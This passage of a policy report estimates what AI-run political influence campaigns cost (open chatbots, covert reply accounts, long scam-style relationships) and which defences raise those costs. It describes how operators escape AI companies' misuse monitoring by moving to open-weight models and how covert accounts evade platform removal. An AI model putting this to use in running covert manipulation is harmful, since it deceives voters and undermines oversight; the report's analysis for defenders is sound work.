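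Musser then added to the model an AI company that watches for misuse and bans the accounts it catches. Each ban makes half an hour to two hours of work for the operator, worth about $7. If human writers are the only alternative, the company has to catch about 4% of drafts before the operator gives up on AI. But an operator who can download an open-weight model that is 90% as reliable will switch to it when the company catches about 0.2%. At that point monitoring has added less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or less than 2.5 cents each, and better detection adds nothing more.

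Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for a company's model that is 75% reliable and an open model that is 70% reliable. Putting the paper's average values into its formula gives only about $96,000 for that pair, so the lower estimate seems safer. According to a plain-language summary of the paper from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Musser worked, a detection rate of about 1% might push operators to open models. Either way, monitoring affects which model operators use more than how much they pay.

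Few operators would gain from training their own model. Musser assumed training one would cost $4.6 million, compared with $600 for adapting an open model, and found that it would pay off only after about 410 million posts. The largest state campaigns in Twitter's public data from 2018 to 2021 had about 17 million posts.

### What has changed since 2023

The highest token price Musser used was $60 per million, for GPT-4. GPT-6 Luna now writes a million tokens for 50 cents, which lowers the cost of a 40-token post from about a quarter of a cent to 0.002 cents. A post that a person checks costs 13 cents, and even free inference would save less than 2 cents of that.

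Removing the person would save the other 12 cents or so. For *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models write 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political personas. One of the four, running on ordinary hardware, then scored all the replies for style, tone and political stance. None of the models refused to write the replies, and most stayed close to their assigned personas. Olejnik concluded that the models are already capable enough and that the remaining obstacle is connecting the parts.

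The experiment doesn't show that the replies were good enough to post. No person rated them, and the scoring model was partly scoring its own output. Most replies also missed their target length by more than 20%. When the far-left and far-right personas answered a counter-argument, the share of extreme replies rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model. That would hurt a campaign trying to win over moderates, so a cautious operator might still pay someone to check the replies.

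Musser's model also covers posts, not conversations. A post counts as finished whether or not anyone reads it, so the formula has no term for finding a reader or maintaining an account. The checking cost is still useful for estimating the cost of supervised conversations, because someone has to read those messages too.

### The 2023 forecast and what happened

Musser also co-wrote *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) with Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues. They had discussed the subject with 30 experts at a workshop in October 2021, over a year before ChatGPT appeared. They described their projections as plausible futures rather than explicit forecasts, but most are specific enough to compare with later events.

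They expected cheaper text to attract a larger and more varied group of propagandists, and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. The Bangladeshi operator who worked alone, the French advertising agency and the Istanbul technology company all fit this prediction, but so few published cases are weak evidence of a general trend.

Goldstein and colleagues also suggested that propagandists might use chatbots to persuade people one to one, though in 2022 they judged that language models were capable of little interactive or long-range dialogue. Models can now hold such conversations, but covert political operators have mostly not used them for one-to-one persuasion. Scammers and openly run American election campaigns did so first.

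The prediction that AI would make propaganda harder to discover has been only partly right. Operators no longer need to paste the same text into hundreds of accounts, which used to give many of them away. But several operations came to light because their operators used ChatGPT or Claude. Olejnik adds that a persona whose style and opinions never vary may look automated.

The paper also predicted that propagandists would turn to open models even if companies restricted the best models. Some Chinese operators had tried open models, but nobody can say how many have switched. Olejnik wrote in *Weaponising AI* (January 2026) that he knew of no agency or platform that systematically identified large operations making significant use of AI.

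The forecast was most accurate about the technology's capabilities. Its cost calculation, like Musser's, compared only ways of producing text, though it listed the means of distributing that text as a separate requirement. Distribution now accounts for most of the cost of conversations.

### An estimate for three forms of campaign

The estimate below gives the cost per person who exchanges messages with the AI, using one standard case for each form of campaign:

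- An open chatbot attracts people through advertisements and sends each of them six long replies, as in the experiments against expert persuaders.
- A covert account posts 50 replies to strangers for each one who answers, then sends that person ten messages. It buys no advertising, so the cost of finding people appears as extra work for the accounts, the staff and the model.
- A long relationship lasts 50 days with 20 short exchanges a day. The pace comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, whose simulated scam dialogues had 30 to 50 messages a day. Ten people start talking for each one who stays.

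Figures marked M come from trials, those marked I are calculated from published numbers with some assumptions, and those marked A are assumptions. Each cell gives the central value in dollars, with the low and high values in brackets.

| Form and cost | 2023 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot: recruitment | 3.63 (2.34–4.80) A | 3.63 (2.34–4.80) M | 3.63 (1.17–9.60) A | 3.63 (0.59–19.20) A |
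| Open chatbot: accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open chatbot: staff | 0.50 (0.05–2.00) A | 0.50 (0.05–2.00) A | 0.50 (0.05–2.00) A | 0.50 (0.05–2.00) A |
| Open chatbot: inference | 0.14 (0.02–0.71) I | 0.05 (0.00–0.24) M | 0.00 (0.00–0.24) I | 0.00 (0.00–0.24) I |
| Open chatbot: total | 4.27 (2.41–7.51) | 4.18 (2.39–7.04) | 4.13 (1.22–11.84) | 4.13 (0.64–21.44) |
| Covert replies: recruitment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
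| Covert replies: accounts | 1.28 (0.03–5.10) I | 1.28 (0.03–5.10) I | 1.28 (0.03–25.00) A | 1.28 (0.03–25.00) A |
| Covert replies: staff | 7.08 (3.54–7.08) I | 3.54 (0.71–7.08) I | 1.42 (0.14–7.08) A | 0.71 (0.07–7.08) A |
| Covert replies: inference | 1.12 (0.19–5.62) I | 0.32 (0.02–1.58) I | 0.00 (0.00–1.58) I | 0.00 (0.00–1.58) I |
| Covert replies: total | 9.48 (3.76–17.80) | 5.14 (0.76–13.76) | 2.70 (0.17–33.66) | 1.99 (0.10–33.66) |
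| Long relationship: recruitment | 36 (12–96) A | 36 (12–96) I | 36 (6–192) A | 36 (3–384) A |
| Long relationship: accounts | 9 (0–85) I | 9 (0–85) I | 9 (0–85) A | 9 (0–85) A |
| Long relationship: staff | 118 (59–118) I | 59 (12–118) I | 24 (2–118) A | 12 (1–118) A |
| Long relationship: inference | 31 (5–153) I | 8 (1–42) I | 0 (0–42) I | 0 (0–42) I |
| Long relationship: total | 193 (76–452) | 112 (24–341) | 68 (8–437) | 57 (4–629) |

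The only measured central values are the open chatbot's recruitment and inference costs, which come from the 2025 trials by Chen and colleagues. Nobody ran such a trial in 2023, so the 2023 column repeats the later recruitment cost. After 2026, the central recruitment cost stays the same, while every two years the low value halves and the high value doubles.

Staff costs for the two covert forms use Musser's estimate of about 12 cents to check each usable message. In the central case, people check every message in 2023, half in 2026, a fifth in 2028 and a tenth in 2030. The high values assume operators never trust the software enough to stop checking. The open chatbot's staff cost of 50 cents per conversation would pay for 100 hours of work at $50 an hour, spread over 10,000 conversations.

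Account costs for covert replies are based on a prepared X account that starts four conversations before the platform removes it. From 2028, the high value assumes that each account also needs a $100 identity, the top of the $70 to $100 range that scammers paid. In long relationships, one such identity is used with ten people.

The high estimates of inference cost assume the frontier model of the time (GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra from 2026), and the low estimates assume a cheap model. The central estimates assume a language model that costs a fifth as much as the frontier one, which gives five cents for the open chatbot in 2026, the amount Chen and colleagues paid. For covert replies, the language model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 60 per message. For long relationships it reads 5,000 and writes 50, because the AI agent in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* worked from a persona, daily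 summaries and the latest messages. After 2026 the central price falls tenfold a year, but the high price stays the same because the best models haven't been getting steadily cheaper.

The low and high totals are both unlikely, because everything would have to go well for the operator at once to reach the low one, or badly to reach the high one. The ranges widen over time. By 2030 the high estimate for a covert conversation is over 300 times the low one, so the central value is a rough guide at best.

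Covert replies cost more per person than an open chatbot in 2026 but less by 2028. They probably persuade less, because messages short and slow enough to pass as human gave up around 30% of the effect in the experiment that tested this. If an open chatbot has a lasting effect of 2 percentage points, as in the invented campaign, and a covert account 1.4 points, the costs per changed mind are:

| Form | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
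|---|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | $209 | $207 | $207 |
| Covert replies | $367 | $193 | $142 |

Covert replies therefore become the cheaper way to change minds by about 2028, if their operators stop checking most messages. Token prices contribute very little to this shift.

### What cheaper inference saves

The next table assumes that inference costs fall 5-, 10- or 40-fold a year for two years while every other cost stays at its 2026 level. The two slower rates are close to the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, and 40-fold is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly fall in the cost of matching GPT-4 on science questions.

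| | 2026 | After two years at 5-fold | At 10-fold | At 40-fold | Free inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertising trial, per vote | $73.63 | $72.67 | $72.64 | $72.63 | $72.63 |
| Covert replies, per person | $5.14 | $4.83 | $4.82 | $4.82 | $4.82 |
| Long relationship, per person | $112.20 | $104.14 | $103.88 | $103.81 | $103.80 |
| Long relationship with existing contacts, frontier model | $53.80 | $13.48 | $12.22 | $11.83 | $11.80 |

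In the Meta trial, free inference would lower the cost per vote from about $74 to about $73. Even if token prices fall at the slowest rate, nearly all of that saving comes within two years. The speed of the decline therefore hardly affects the cost of this kind of campaign.

The exception is the last row, which describes an operator who already has people to talk to, like the Iranian opposition network that impersonated an activist to his friends. That operator pays nothing for recruitment, uses Astra and has staff check one message in ten. Inference makes up $42 of the $53.80 total, and would cost about $82 if the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply. A fivefold yearly decline in inference prices would cut the $53.80 by three-quarters in two years, but an operator who always uses the best model available might see no decline.

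Checking messages is the largest cost of an ordinary long relationship, at $59 of the $112 total in 2026. The total falls quickly as people check fewer messages, then levels off at around $45 for recruitment and accounts, which automation doesn't reduce in this model.

One way to test these figures is to compare them with the cost of human labour. A coerced worker who costs $1,000 a month, the illustrative figure used earlier, and keeps 100 conversations going would cost about $17 per 50-day relationship. In 2023, inference alone with GPT-4 would have cost $153 for the same relationship. With Luna, inference costs 53 cents, but the AI is cheaper than the worker only if people check fewer than about one message in seven. This fits insiders' statements in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour still cost less than AI. It also fits the more recent estimate that AI could cut the cost of a romance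 scam by over 90%, though that estimate would apply only to scammers who leave the model largely unsupervised.

### Ranking the inputs

The next table shows how much the cost per changed mind varies when one input moves across its plausible range in 2026 and the others stay fixed. A figure of 10 means the cost is ten times as high at one end of the range as at the other. In the baseline, the effect in an experiment is 10 points, half of that survives in the real world, and 40% of what survives lasts until the election. Covert replies have 30% less effect. The four costs move across the 2026 ranges given above.

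| Input and range | Open chatbot | Covert replies | Long relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect that survives outside an experiment (1% to 100%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replies needed to start one conversation (10 to 500) | – | 30 | – |
| Effect in the experiment (2 to 20 points) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the effect that lasts (14% to 100%) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Staff | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
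| Accounts | – | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Recruitment | 1.9 | – | 2.0 |
| Inference | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The real-world discount ranks first because so little is known about it. One end of its range is the lowest estimate any expert gave Chen and colleagues for a video advertisement, and the other is their own assumption that a chatbot keeps its full effect. A good field experiment could narrow the range a great deal.

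Effect size depends partly on the question. The low value is close to the two declared votes per hundred conversations that chatbots gained for American presidential candidates. The high value is about what Chen and colleagues (2026) measured on college tuition. They also found that instructing models to rely on information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but GPT-4.1 considerably less so. An operator may therefore have to test each new model on real people, which adds a staff cost that price lists don't include.

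For a covert campaign, the number of replies needed to start a conversation is the second most important input, well behind the real-world discount. The central figure of 50 is a guess. Platforms could measure the actual number, but *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, notes that outside researchers often can't see how such campaigns work over time and across platforms.

Inference comes last in all three columns. Musser likewise found that none of his main results depended much on it.

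The order of the inputs by influence could change by 2030. Recruitment for an open chatbot then costs between $0.59 and $19.20, a range wide enough to vary the cost per changed mind 18-fold. That would make recruitment the second most influential input, after the real-world discount. The inputs can also move together. For example, an operator who saves money by using a cheaper model may lose some of the persuasive effect.

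### What could break the curve

Costs could fall most in campaigns run through chatbots that people already use, since whoever controls one has no recruitment cost. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. With millions of users, the staff cost per person is also close to zero. That leaves five cents of inference per person, or $2.50 per changed mind if the lasting effect is 2 points. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut this to 25 cents. The owner may already be paying for the conversation, so the added cost could be lower still. These figures leave out the cost of building or taking over the chatbot, and of losing its users if they find out about the campaign.

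Long relationships would have to be far more persuasive than single conversations to be cost-effective with ordinary voters. At the central 2026 costs, a relationship costs 27 times as much as a conversation with an open chatbot, so it would need a lasting effect of about 54 points to match the conversation's cost per changed mind. By 2030 it would still need about 27 points. No experiment has found a lasting political effect that large. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, but warn that long-term use would be expensive.

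Public distrust would raise the cost of changing a mind by making people less willing to start a conversation and harder to persuade once in one. In one of the experiments described earlier, a short warning about AI persuasion roughly halved its effect. If people also became half as willing to start a conversation, an open chatbot would cost about $7.80 per person instead of $4.18. Together, the two changes would raise the cost of each changed mind from $209 to about $780. Covert campaigns would avoid some of this increase, but only while people believed they were talking to a person.

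Stricter identity checks would mainly affect covert accounts. Goldstein and colleagues listed proof of personhood, a requirement that users show they are real people, among the possible defences, but cautioned that some defences have harmful side effects. If each account needed a $100 identity and still started only four conversations, a covert campaign's cost per changed mind would rise from $367 to about $2,060 at 2026 costs. In 2030 it would rise from $142 to about $1,840, a 13-fold increase, because accounts make up a larger share of the total cost as automation gets cheaper. An operator who could rent genuine accounts from their owners might avoid much of this increase.

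Rival campaigns could cancel each other out. Olejnik expects everyone involved in elections to use these tools, which would leave access broadly equal. Suppose two opposing campaigns each spend $1 million at $209 per changed mind. Each wins about 4,800 people, so the balance stays the same, but whichever stopped first would fall behind by about 4,800. Lower costs could therefore lead both sides to spend more without changing the result. A secret campaign might still gain an advantage if its opponents didn't know to respond.

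*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how falling persuasion costs might affect political elites who need a majority for their policies. In the model, each additional person costs more to persuade than the last. If total cost grew with the square of the number of people persuaded, for example, a tenfold fall in costs would let an elite with the same goal afford to persuade only about three times as many. The averages used above ignore this effect. They probably underestimate what a very large campaign would pay per person, because it would run out of people who are easy to persuade.

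Kunievsky also finds that an elite with no rival, unsure which policy it will want next, prefers to keep the public close to evenly divided, because it can then cheaply shift the majority either way. When two rivals alternate in power, each has some reason to build a larger majority that would be expensive for the other to overturn. The model is theoretical and uses no data on actual campaigns. But if rivals behave this way, the cost of changing a person's mind will depend partly on what the other side spent last time, and projections based on token prices cannot capture that.

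## Cost thresholds that would change how defenders act

Cheaper campaigns call for a different defence only when operators start to behave differently. This could happen at four points:

- Open campaigns find conversation cheaper than advertising.
- Operators can replace an account for less than it costs a platform to remove it.
- A small group can afford to talk to every persuadable voter.
- One person can do the work of an office.

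Accounts and staff are already cheap enough for some operators who only publish posts, but there is no good evidence that campaigns built on conversation have reached any of the four thresholds.

### When conversation beats advertising

An open campaign that wants to change minds has a financial reason to switch when

> cost per conversation / its lasting real-world effect < cost per ad view / its lasting real-world effect

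At $3.68 per conversation and five cents per view of an advertisement, a conversation must have about 74 times the advertisement's effect to be equally cost-effective. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations had 1.5 to 2.3 times the effect of a video. Even if a conversation kept its full effect outside the experiment, it would be the better buy only if the video kept less than 2% to 3% of its own. The experts' median guess for the share the video keeps was 14%, so campaigns probably haven't reached this threshold, but the lowest guess, 1%, leaves open the possibility that they have.

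Advertising may cost less than five cents a view. Google data that Chen and colleagues also cite put the price at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices, a conversation would need roughly 450 to 1,360 times the effect of an advertisement to be as cost-effective.

*Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, compares shifts of about 10 points from chatbots with 0.5 to 2 points from television and digital advertising. On these figures, a conversation is 5 to 20 times as persuasive as an ad, still far short of 74 times.

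Campaigns might switch to AI texting anyway, because they can also use it to learn what voters care about. US campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. One percent of that would pay for about 5 million conversations at $3.68 each, if that many people were willing to talk.

A switch to chatbots would weaken public archives of political advertisements, because an archive can show the ad inviting people to talk but not what the chatbot said to each person. Disclosure inside the conversation would become more important, and so would rules requiring sponsors to keep a record of the chatbot's instructions.

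### When replacing an account costs less than removing it

An operator can outlast a platform in a contest of spending when

> verification + preparation + recruitment spending lost with the account < platform's cost of finding and removing it

An operator loses about 10 cents when a platform removes an unprepared X account and $5.10 when it removes a prepared one. The loss could reach $105 if the prepared account had just started 50 conversations at $2.00 each. Platforms don't publish what a removal costs them. If it cost $1 per account, a figure assumed for illustration, the platform would spend more than the operator loses when it removes an unprepared account, but less when it removes a prepared one.

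Removing accounts deters an operator when each account costs more than it earns before it is removed. Suppose a sponsor values a changed mind at $200 and a covert conversation has a lasting effect of 1.4 percentage points, which makes each conversation worth $2.80. On the central estimates for 2026, staff and inference alone cost $3.86 per conversation, so the operator loses money even if accounts are free. By 2030 those two costs fall to $0.71, leaving $2.09 per conversation to cover the account. A $5.10 account would then pay for itself by its third conversation.

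Platforms would therefore have to catch accounts earlier as campaigns' staff costs fall. Removing accounts one at a time after users complain would become much less useful. Checking accounts before they can message strangers would become more useful, as would methods that find a whole network at once.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for accounts that act together in statistically unusual ways, with public audits. They expect operators to respond by imitating real grassroots movements, which also produce sudden bursts of activity, so a stricter detector would silence more genuine activists. Platforms also have a reason to search less thoroughly than they could, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

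### When a small group can talk to everyone persuadable

The third threshold compares a campaign's full bill with the group's budget:

> persuadable voters × cost per conversation ≤ budget

A campaign aimed at one million voters would cost $3.68 million at the price in the Meta trial, or $200,000 at 20 cents per voter. With a lasting effect of 2 points, either campaign would change 20,000 minds, at $184 or $10 each. For a group with $200,000, the price in the Meta trial would have to fall 18-fold, to 20 cents. Even the low estimate for an open chatbot in 2030 is higher than that, at 64 cents. To get down to 20 cents, a texting campaign with the reply rate seen in Wisconsin would have to pay less than 0.2 cents per text.

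This inequality assumes that everyone is willing to talk. In the Meta trial, only one in 264 people who saw the unpaid advertisement wrote anything. If a group showed it to a million persuadable voters, about 3,800 would talk, at a cost of $14,000, and about 76 would change their minds. A small group can therefore already afford to talk to everyone who answers a single invitation, but so few people answer that the response rate matters at least as much as the price.

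If both improved, rules aimed at large spenders would become less effective, because a group could reach a whole electorate while spending too little to attract attention. Rules that apply at any level of spending would become more useful, as would limits on how many strangers one sender may contact.

Some of the groups that would benefit from lower costs are harmless or useful. AEI expects low-cost chatbots to help campaigns with limited resources, and Hackenburg and colleagues think they could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. A defence that only raises prices would stop these groups before it stopped a government.

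### When one person can replace an office

One person working full time can run a campaign alone when

> weekly hours of work × share that still needs a person ≤ 40

An office of ten people works 400 hours a week, so for one person working 40 hours to match it, AI would have to do 90% of the work. For one person to replace the more than 80 Internet Research Agency employees who worked on American audiences, AI would have to do nearly 99%. Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold, less than 10% human oversight, therefore corresponds to one person replacing an office of about ten. Nobody has measured AI's share of the work in a real conversational campaign. For publishing posts, the lone operator in Bangladesh seems to have passed this threshold already.

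Investigators have learned a great deal from the traces that staff leave. Musser could estimate Russian wages because the Internet Research Agency had advertised jobs. A reporter from the newspaper *Fontanka* interviewed at a similar organization, was offered a job, and learned that employees had to write 200 comments per shift. Documents can also expose a company. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus mentions a cache released by the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security that describes GoLaxy, an influence system built on data harvesting, profiling and AI personas.

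Someone who works alone places no job advertisements and has no former employees to talk to journalists. Undercover reporting and leaks would therefore become less useful to defenders, and records held by other companies would become more useful. If a lone operator uses an AI model for everything, the company that runs the model can see the whole operation. If the operator runs an open-weight model instead, defenders lose that source and are left mainly with payment records and what the platforms can see.

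### Which costs defences raise

The table applies several defences to the central cost estimates for 2026. For covert accounts, a defence that halves the number of people who start talking raises the number of replies the operator needs to start one conversation from 50 to 100.

| Result of the defence | Open chatbot, per changed mind | Covert replies, per changed mind |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | $209 | $367 |
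| Inference costs twice as much | $212 | $390 |
| Accounts cost twice as much | $209 | $459 |
| Half as many people start talking | $391 | $688 |
| The conversation has half the effect | $418 | $734 |

Monitoring by AI companies raises the cost of inference, which is the least effective cost to raise. Musser found that monitoring adds little to operators' costs once they can switch to open models. It is more useful for detecting operations, many of which came to light through an AI company's records. The drawback is that companies examine private conversations and decide which political work to allow. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

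Phone and identity checks make accounts more expensive. The high verification prices in Japan and Australia suggest that strict rules can have this effect, but nobody has shown that such rules reduce the number of influence operations.

Proof of personhood could have a larger effect, but it has greater drawbacks. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves but post anonymously, with repeated checks to limit hijacking.

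They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee, which honest users would have to pay too. A $1 fee would make an unprepared X account 11 times as expensive. For a prepared account that starts four conversations, it would add only 25 cents to each, or about 5% to the cost per changed mind. So the fee would work much better against bots that only post or like than against accounts that hold conversations.

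Limits on contacting strangers raise recruitment costs for both open and covert campaigns. Phone companies have started to impose such limits without any new law. Campaigns & Elections reports, for example, that Apple can now filter text solicitations out of the main inbox. If a filter hid half of a campaign's texts, each reply would cost about twice as much. The same filter could hide a reminder to vote or a charity's appeal, and a cap on messages to strangers would also hinder journalists and community organizers. No one has published measurements of how much filters or caps reduce political persuasion.

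Governments can ban a channel outright. Wisconsin Public Radio notes that the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voice calls illegal after a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice with AI told New Hampshire residents to skip the 2024 primary. Two years later, campaigns were using AI to send texts.

### Labels, warnings and corrective chatbots

Reducing the effect of a conversation is the most powerful defence in the table, but the most popular way to attempt it, disclosing that AI is being used, probably doesn't work. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that posed as a teacher. In research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-generated also didn't make them less persuasive.

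Labeling a message as AI-written might even help the persuader. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which everyone read the same argument against their own view. People who believed an AI had written it were more receptive than those who believed a person had. In another experiment, people who believed the author was an AI were also more willing to share the argument and look for more information.

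Telling people what an AI may be trying to do works better. Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning that roughly halved the effect and costs almost nothing to display. But such a warning could also make people distrust accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot that lost 28% of its influence was correcting misconceptions. Widespread warnings would therefore weaken corrective chatbots, which some researchers propose as another defence.

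Defenders also have to find people for corrective chatbots to talk to. If a hostile campaign changes two minds per hundred conversations, a defender who doesn't know whose minds changed has to approach all hundred people. The correction would then cost at least as much as the campaign. Defenders may also have to repeat it, since people in an earlier experiment identified misinformation better with an AI's help but gained no lasting skill.

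Schroeder and colleagues call government-backed counter-messaging perhaps the most perilous of their proposals, because those in power could use it to suppress dissent. They would allow it only with clear labels and independent oversight, and only where someone has verified that manipulation is taking place.

Platforms could instead limit how much and how fast an account can write. In the test by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI lost about 30% of its effect when it wrote at human length and speed. A similar limit in political chats might hardly bother people, since they already write that way. It would have little effect on covert accounts that already write like humans, and none on a chatbot on a party's own website.

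### The dispute over AI swarms

Researchers disagree about how much of this defence to build now. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and 21 colleagues from computer science, psychology and other fields expect that one operator will be able to run thousands of personas that create a false appearance of agreement. Because people take cues from what their peers seem to believe, these personas could influence people who never talk to them.

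The authors describe these harms as conditional, and swarms of this kind haven't been shown to be common. *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (UBC News, 2026), published by one author's university, calls full-scale swarms theoretical. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) finds that the components are emerging but that wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms remains unproven.

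Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the scenario of AI skewing elections "isn't even close". Political views are hard to change, attention is scarce, and people discount messages from sources they distrust. Simon also compares the alarm about AI with earlier claims about Cambridge Analytica, whose targeted political advertising had much less influence than its reputation suggested. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

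Schroeder and colleagues note that the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. A sceptic can reply that the agency lacked people's attention, which AI doesn't create.

A central disagreement is whether covert replies also persuade bystanders, whom the cost formula leaves out. In the central estimate, a covert account posts 50 replies for each person who answers. Suppose that 20 other people read each reply and that one reader in 10,000 changes their mind. These invented numbers would add 0.1 changed minds to the 0.014 from the conversation and cut the cost per changed mind from $367 to about $45. If bystanders are unaffected, the cost stays at $367. Measuring the effect on bystanders would do more to settle the disagreement than another test of how persuasive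 a chatbot is in private.

The 2024 elections are good evidence that cheap AI text is not enough to swing a vote. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because models have since become much better at running accounts and long campaigns. Sceptics have the stronger case on mass persuasion today, because recruitment remains expensive. The case for preparing is strongest where one operator might replace an office of staff, because investigators would lose sources they still rely on.

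Both sides worry about trust. Simon thinks careless use of AI by governments, parties and news media could do more harm than deliberate persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign can also make people doubt genuine speech. Publicizing every minor operation could therefore help such operators. Marcus, who co-wrote the swarm paper, concludes that bans can't stop these campaigns and that defenders should change "the economics of manipulation".

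That approach would also need several defences at once. *Content Warfare* (Farooq, 2024) cites Goldstein and colleagues, who concluded that no single measure was feasible, highly effective and free of serious side effects.

### Rules on disclosure and spending

North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule for campaigns that use generative AI to give voters information about elections.

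These rules are worth having because they let people decide whether to continue, but the experiments suggest they won't make the chatbot much less persuasive. They are also easy for an open campaign to follow. The assistant that texted Wisconsin voters identified itself as virtual in the sample message published by Wisconsin Public Radio.

Campaign-finance law can fail to cover a chatbot, and Canada's rules are an example. Online political messages count as advertising there only if they have, or would normally have, a "placement cost", meaning a payment for space or access to an audience. Advertising must name whoever authorized it, and large platforms must list it in a public registry. A chatbot on a party's own website has no placement cost, so neither rule applies to it.

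The placement test depends on recruitment cost. It therefore works worst when a campaign already has an audience, which is also when conversation is cheapest. Lin proposes three changes:

- Election officials would treat payments to embed a chatbot, promote it or deliver conversations as placement costs.
- Campaigns would report development and running costs in a standard way.
- Partisan chatbots would have to identify themselves as AI and name their sponsor all year, not only around elections.

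Sponsors would also have to keep a written record of what each chatbot may promote and which claims it must avoid. This protects voters' privacy better than storing every conversation, but it can't reveal when a chatbot ignored its instructions.

Canadian parties must report what they spend on online communications during an election, even if the messages don't count as advertising. Chatbot costs therefore fall under existing spending limits. But as the price per conversation falls, a party can hold more conversations under the same limit. A $200,000 cap allows about 54,000 conversations at $3.68 each and a million at 20 cents. If prices fell that far, lawmakers who wanted to preserve the effect of the cap would have to limit the number of conversations as well as spending.

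Covert foreign operators would ignore all of these rules, but the rules could still help investigators. Honest campaigns would name their sponsors, so a political chatbot with no named sponsor would stand out.

### What to measure every quarter

Defenders could track the four thresholds with a few regular measurements. The last column gives rough warning levels based on the estimates above, except the 10% response rate, which is a judgement.

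| Indicator | What it would reveal | Latest value | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation in a repeated advertising trial | Whether conversation could beat advertising | $3.68 | About 80 cents |
| Share of people who answer one invitation | Whether a small group could reach most voters | 0.4% for an advertisement, 0.9% for a text | 10% |
| Conversations per covert account before removal | Whether removal still deters | Unknown; 4 assumed | 3, once staff costs have fallen |
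| Hours of human work per simulated campaign | Whether one person could replace an office | Unknown | A tenth of what a ten-person team needs |

The 80-cent level assumes that a chatbot has 2.3 times the effect of a video, and that all of the chatbot's effect lasts but only 14% of the video's does. Chatbots probably lose some of their effect outside experiments, so conversation would have to become even cheaper.

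The advertising trial would be cheap to repeat. Spending $2,000, ten times the original budget, would produce about 550 conversations and reduce the margin of error to less than 10%. Researchers should use the same advertisement each time. They should also compare results with those from the same point in earlier election cycles, because advertising prices rise before a vote.

AI companies already run simulated campaigns, and they could give the same ones to teams of people to measure how many hours the work takes. They should also test the best open-weight models, because operators can use those without any company monitoring them.

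Account prices are worth tracking mainly as a warning, because a sudden increase in one country before an election may mean that someone is buying accounts in bulk.

Only platforms can count how many people a covert account engages before they remove it. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form. They also want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic. For this purpose, those figures would have to include how long each removed account lasted and how many people replied to it, without identifying them.
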